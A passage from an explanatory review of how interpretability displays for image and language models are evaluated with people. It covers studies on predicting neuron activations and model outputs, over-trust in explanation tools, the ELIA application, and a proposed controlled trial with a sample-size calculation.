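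| Choose the better model | Pick the network that will do better in another country | The display helps with a practical decision | With two models, half of all guesses are right |
| Repair the model | Change the training data so that errors on new images shrink | The person's account is good enough to act on | A standard fix may work whatever the cause |

Many studies collect ratings instead. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience viewed gradient maps from three networks and rated, on five-point scales, whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. Ratings matter because people won't use a tool they dislike. But ratings have no correct answer, so a participant who completely misreads a map can still give it full marks. High trust is also a bad result if the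 classification is wrong.

Case studies with a few experts show that a discovery is possible with a display, and they often expose flaws in its design. They can't show that the display caused the discovery, because nobody attempts the same problem without it.

Good results on these tasks don't prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation showed. A display also has to pass tests on the model.

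### What the field measures

Visual analytics researchers rarely test whether their displays help people understand a model. La Rosa and colleagues reviewed how developers had evaluated 67 systems. Only five systems had a user study with quantitative results, and all five dealt with attribution or with what the model's inner parts had learned. Another 16 had a user study that reported only descriptive feedback. For 24 systems, the only evaluation was a usage scenario, in which the developers themselves walk through an example.

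In *explAIner*, Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019) report a typical feedback study. They built a visual analytics system into TensorBoard and worked through it with nine people, from novices to model developers. Such sessions produce good suggestions for the next version, but you can't tell from nine people and no comparison group how much the system improves anyone's understanding.

La Rosa and colleagues call for standard benchmarks with fixed data and tasks, so that researchers can compare systems. Independent testing would also require access to the systems, but only 23 of the 67 had public source code, and 42 had neither code nor a demonstration.

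A newer review, *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), examined 331 figures from 128 papers published at the main visual analytics conferences between 2010 and 2024. The model's output appeared in 93.8% of the papers and its input data in 58.6%. Statistical charts were the most common type of display (68.8%), and the most common purpose was to evaluate the model's performance (69.5%). Papers on the model's structure and internal states became more frequent after 2017 but have declined recently. They receive a disproportionately high number of citations per year.

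These numbers are approximate. People coded 46 of the papers, and language models coded the other 82, with F1 scores (a measure of agreement with human labels) between 0.74 and 0.85. The selection procedure kept at most three figures per paper and gave priority to those showing an overview, performance or mechanism, which may have inflated the share for performance. Even so, the typical display in this literature seems to show how well a model performed rather than how it reached a prediction.

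### Predicting what activates a neuron

Some of the best controlled experiments tested synthetic images of the kind used in feature visualisation. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for one channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. These images were either synthetic or ordinary photographs. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly.

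The first experiment had ten participants, and a second with 23 replicated its findings. People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that researchers had picked for their clear synthetic images were not significantly easier than random ones.

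The synthetic images are therefore informative, but less so than the simple alternative used as a baseline. Without that baseline, the 82% result would have looked like a clear success.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023) used the same task to compare nine networks. They recruited more than 1,900 people online and tested 84 randomly chosen units, mostly channels, from each network. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. Training on 400 million images instead of one million did not make networks easier to interpret.

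The 80% figure depends on an easy task, because people chose between two photographs from the extremes of the unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two networks with photographs from the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit very strongly. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. People had apparently learned what a unit's most extreme cases look like, but much less about how it normally behaves. Feature pages that list only the strongest examples could mislead readers in the same way.

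These results provide little evidence about the effect of depth, because the networks, which included a 50-layer ResNet and a 201-layer DenseNet, also differed in design and size. In most of them, how easy a unit was to interpret had no substantial relation to its position between input and output, but in the two networks trained on the larger collection, units in later layers were easier to interpret. The task also tests people on one unit at a time, so good scores would not show that anyone could follow a computation through 201 layers.

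### Predicting the model's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether attribution maps help people predict the output of a whole network. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new images. Some participants saw an attribution map with each of the five images, some saw no map, and a control group saw a map of visually striking areas, made without using the network. Nobody saw maps while guessing, because a map can give away the prediction without teaching anything about the network.

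The researchers used three tasks. In one, the network told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard for lay people to tell apart. The third used a network that often confused two species of fox. About 240 people per task passed the quality checks, or roughly 30 for each kind of map. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests.

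| Task | No map | Control map | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 74.0% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM gave the largest gain on huskies and wolves, where people needed to notice the background. On the leaves, the gradient and SmoothGrad helped significantly but Grad-CAM did not. No method helped significantly on the fox task, which was the closest to explaining an unexpected error.

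Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when the important parts of the two classes look alike. A map can direct someone to a fox's ears, but doesn't show whether the network responded to their shape, size or colour. Maps helped less in tasks where the highlighted areas were more similar, which supports this explanation, but with only three tasks it is hard to rule out others. If the explanation is right, a map is likely to help with the Disney World image when the cause is something as recognisable as a car park, but unlikely to help when it is a subtle texture of the asphalt. Colin and colleagues also found that scores from deletion tests did not predict which methods helped people.

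### Trusting the tool too much

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked 11 data scientists to examine a model that predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted several faults. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Six participants used a model designed to be easy to read, and five used SHAP scores for a different model.

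Four of the 11 identified the problem with the ages. Three noticed that two columns contained the same information about education, and only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names. Ten recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but recognising this depends more on general knowledge than on a good chart.

Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even though they all had a tutorial. In this exercise and a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, people tended to favour deploying the model even though they had noticed something suspicious. They did so even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, although this happened less often among more experienced people. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts.

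The models were not deep networks, and every participant used a tool, so the study can't show whether the tools did more good than harm. But professionals misread the charts even though they were far simpler than an attribution graph. A more complicated display of a deep network is unlikely to remove the problem.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies test newer kinds of explanation instead of repeating the older experiments, so they neither confirm nor reverse the earlier results. The most relevant to visual analytics is *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), which added interaction to three kinds of explanation for image models: heatmaps, concepts and typical examples. Interaction gave users more control and helped them find relevant information quickly, but also created new difficulties. The researchers recommend choosing the default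 view carefully, keeping controls independent of one another and limiting the range of possible outputs.

In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people from 21 countries looked at heatmaps for images with at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on. They did not know which object the model had been asked about, so their answers could be wrong. The study tested whether people could read the heatmaps, but did not test whether they were faithful to the model.

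*FaCT* (2025) compared concepts from early and late layers of a 121-layer DenseNet and tested whether showing attribution maps with the example images made a difference. The researchers divided 460 questions among ten groups of participants and received 38 complete responses, so about four people answered each question. That may be enough to average over all the early or late concepts, but not to judge any one of them.

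Testing features one by one is also slow. Participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) named the concept behind a feature of a vision model and then predicted how strongly the feature would respond to new images. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features, and only 16 of the 21 participants gave usable answers. At that speed, studies with people can check only a small sample of the features in a dictionary.

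### ELIA

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, present a web application meant to make the inner workings of a language model understandable to non-specialists. It analyses OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, and has three pages:

- **Attribution analysis** shows an interactive heatmap of how much each input token influenced each output token. It also lists similar documents from the training data, which may or may not have affected the answer.
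- **Function vectors** compares the model's last-layer activations for the user's prompt with average activations for 120 kinds of instruction, such as translation or naming a capital. It displays the result as a three-dimensional map and two charts.
- **Circuit tracing** draws a graph of active features, using a small cross-layer transcoder with 512 features per layer. Users can explore part of the graph, open single features and see what happens when paths are removed.

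For the prompt "The capital of France is", the heatmap highlights "France", the map places the prompt near other questions about capitals, and the graph shows features for country-related terms and geographical knowledge.

ELIA also explains its charts in words. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives an image of the chart and a summary of the main numbers, writes a short explanation, and then splits it into separate claims. A program checks the numerical claims against the data, and the same model judges the more general ones.

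On the test prompts, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed. The rate was 89% for the heatmaps and above 96% for the other two pages. The text therefore mostly matches the charts, but this check doesn't test whether the charts describe OLMo-2 accurately. The check is also lenient on general claims. In one published example, the checker accepted a statement about what early layers do because it matched a "well-established general principle". A reader could mistake such a statement, which is only a common belief about transformers, for a finding about how OLMo-2 processed that prompt.

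Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. In a session of about an hour, each student used and rated all three pages, answered questions and gave an interview. They rated the function vector and circuit pages significantly higher than the attribution page (p = 0.006). The three-dimensional map had a median clarity score of 5 out of 5, while the heatmap had a median ease-of-use score of 3.

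The study did measure comprehension, with three multiple-choice questions per page. The average share of correct answers was 0.95 for novices, 0.98 for intermediate users and 1.00 for experts. Because prior experience did not correlate significantly with the scores (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23), Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system reduced barriers for beginners, but this is weak evidence. Novices missed less than half a question out of nine on average, so the test was too easy to reveal much difference. With 18 people, the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.2 to 0.7. Nobody used the pages without the written explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations helped.

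The finding that users preferred interactive displays has a similar weakness. It comes mainly from the interviews, in which students praised the three-dimensional map and the tool for exploring part of the graph but found heatmaps confusing. ELIA's heatmap is also interactive, however, and the pages differ in subject and chart type, so the students may have been responding to those differences rather than to interactivity. They also found the main circuit graph overwhelming and often relied on the facilitator, whose help someone using ELIA alone would not have. The evaluations of *ConceptViz* and *DECODE* also lacked a group with a static display.

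### A trial for the population network

To test whether an interactive display for the population network helps people more than a static report, a team could start by introducing a known fault. It adds swimming pools to training images of crowded areas and retrains the network, so that pools raise the population estimate. It then pastes pools into 500 new images to confirm that the estimates rise, and pastes in plain patches of the same size to confirm that the patches don't have the same effect. Without these checks, a participant who says that pools make no difference might be right.

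The participants are people with at least a year of experience in machine learning, since the display is for developers. The team assigns them at random to four groups:

- **No explanation.** They see images, true populations and the network's estimates.
- **Static report.** They also see fixed attribution maps and the most active features for 40 images, the 20 with the largest errors and 20 chosen at random. A rule set in advance makes the selection, so that nobody who knows about the pools can pick the most revealing images.
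- **Interactive display.** They have the same methods but can choose the images, edit them, switch features off and rerun the network.
- **Control display.** They have the same controls, but the maps and features come from other images. This shows whether people do better merely because they are busier.

Everyone gets 30 minutes. The team then removes the display and shows each person 40 new images. For each image, the person predicts whether the network will estimate more than twice the true population. The network does so for half of the images, and the team balances other clues, such as building density, between the two halves. The main outcome is the share of correct predictions, and the main comparison is between the interactive display and the static report.

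Participants also write down what they think causes the errors, and someone who doesn't know which group they are in scores the answers. They then choose between this network and a copy without the fault, which measures over-trust. Finally, they rate their satisfaction. If the ratings are high but accuracy is no better than with the static report, people like the display but it doesn't improve their understanding.

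The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and on how much individual scores vary, measured by their standard deviation σ. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Zimmermann and colleagues treated 10 percentage points as the smallest difference of practical importance and found a standard deviation of 0.15 in a pilot study. Their figure describes variation between units, not people, so the team should run its own pilot, but it is a reasonable starting point:

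n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.0225 / 0.01 ≈ 36

Four groups of 36 require 144 people, so the team has to recruit 180 if a fifth of them give unusable data. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 710 people, roughly four times as many. A study with two groups of nine could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

The result would apply to only one network and one fault. Attribution maps are well suited to visible cues such as a swimming pool or the snowy background in Colin and colleagues' study, so the team should repeat the trial with a subtler fault before claiming that the display works in general. If the interactive group does better, the team also won't know whether browsing or rerunning the network made the difference. To find out, they could add a group that can browse but not rerun the network.

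To test whether the display's advantage shrinks with depth, the team would need two networks with the same fault and similar accuracy but different depths, perhaps 20 and 100 layers. The team would measure the difference between the interactive and static groups for each network, then compare the two differences. To detect a 10-point change in the advantage, such as from 15 points to 5, it would need about 71 people with usable data in each of four groups, or 284 in total, compared with 72 for the interactive and static groups in the basic trial.
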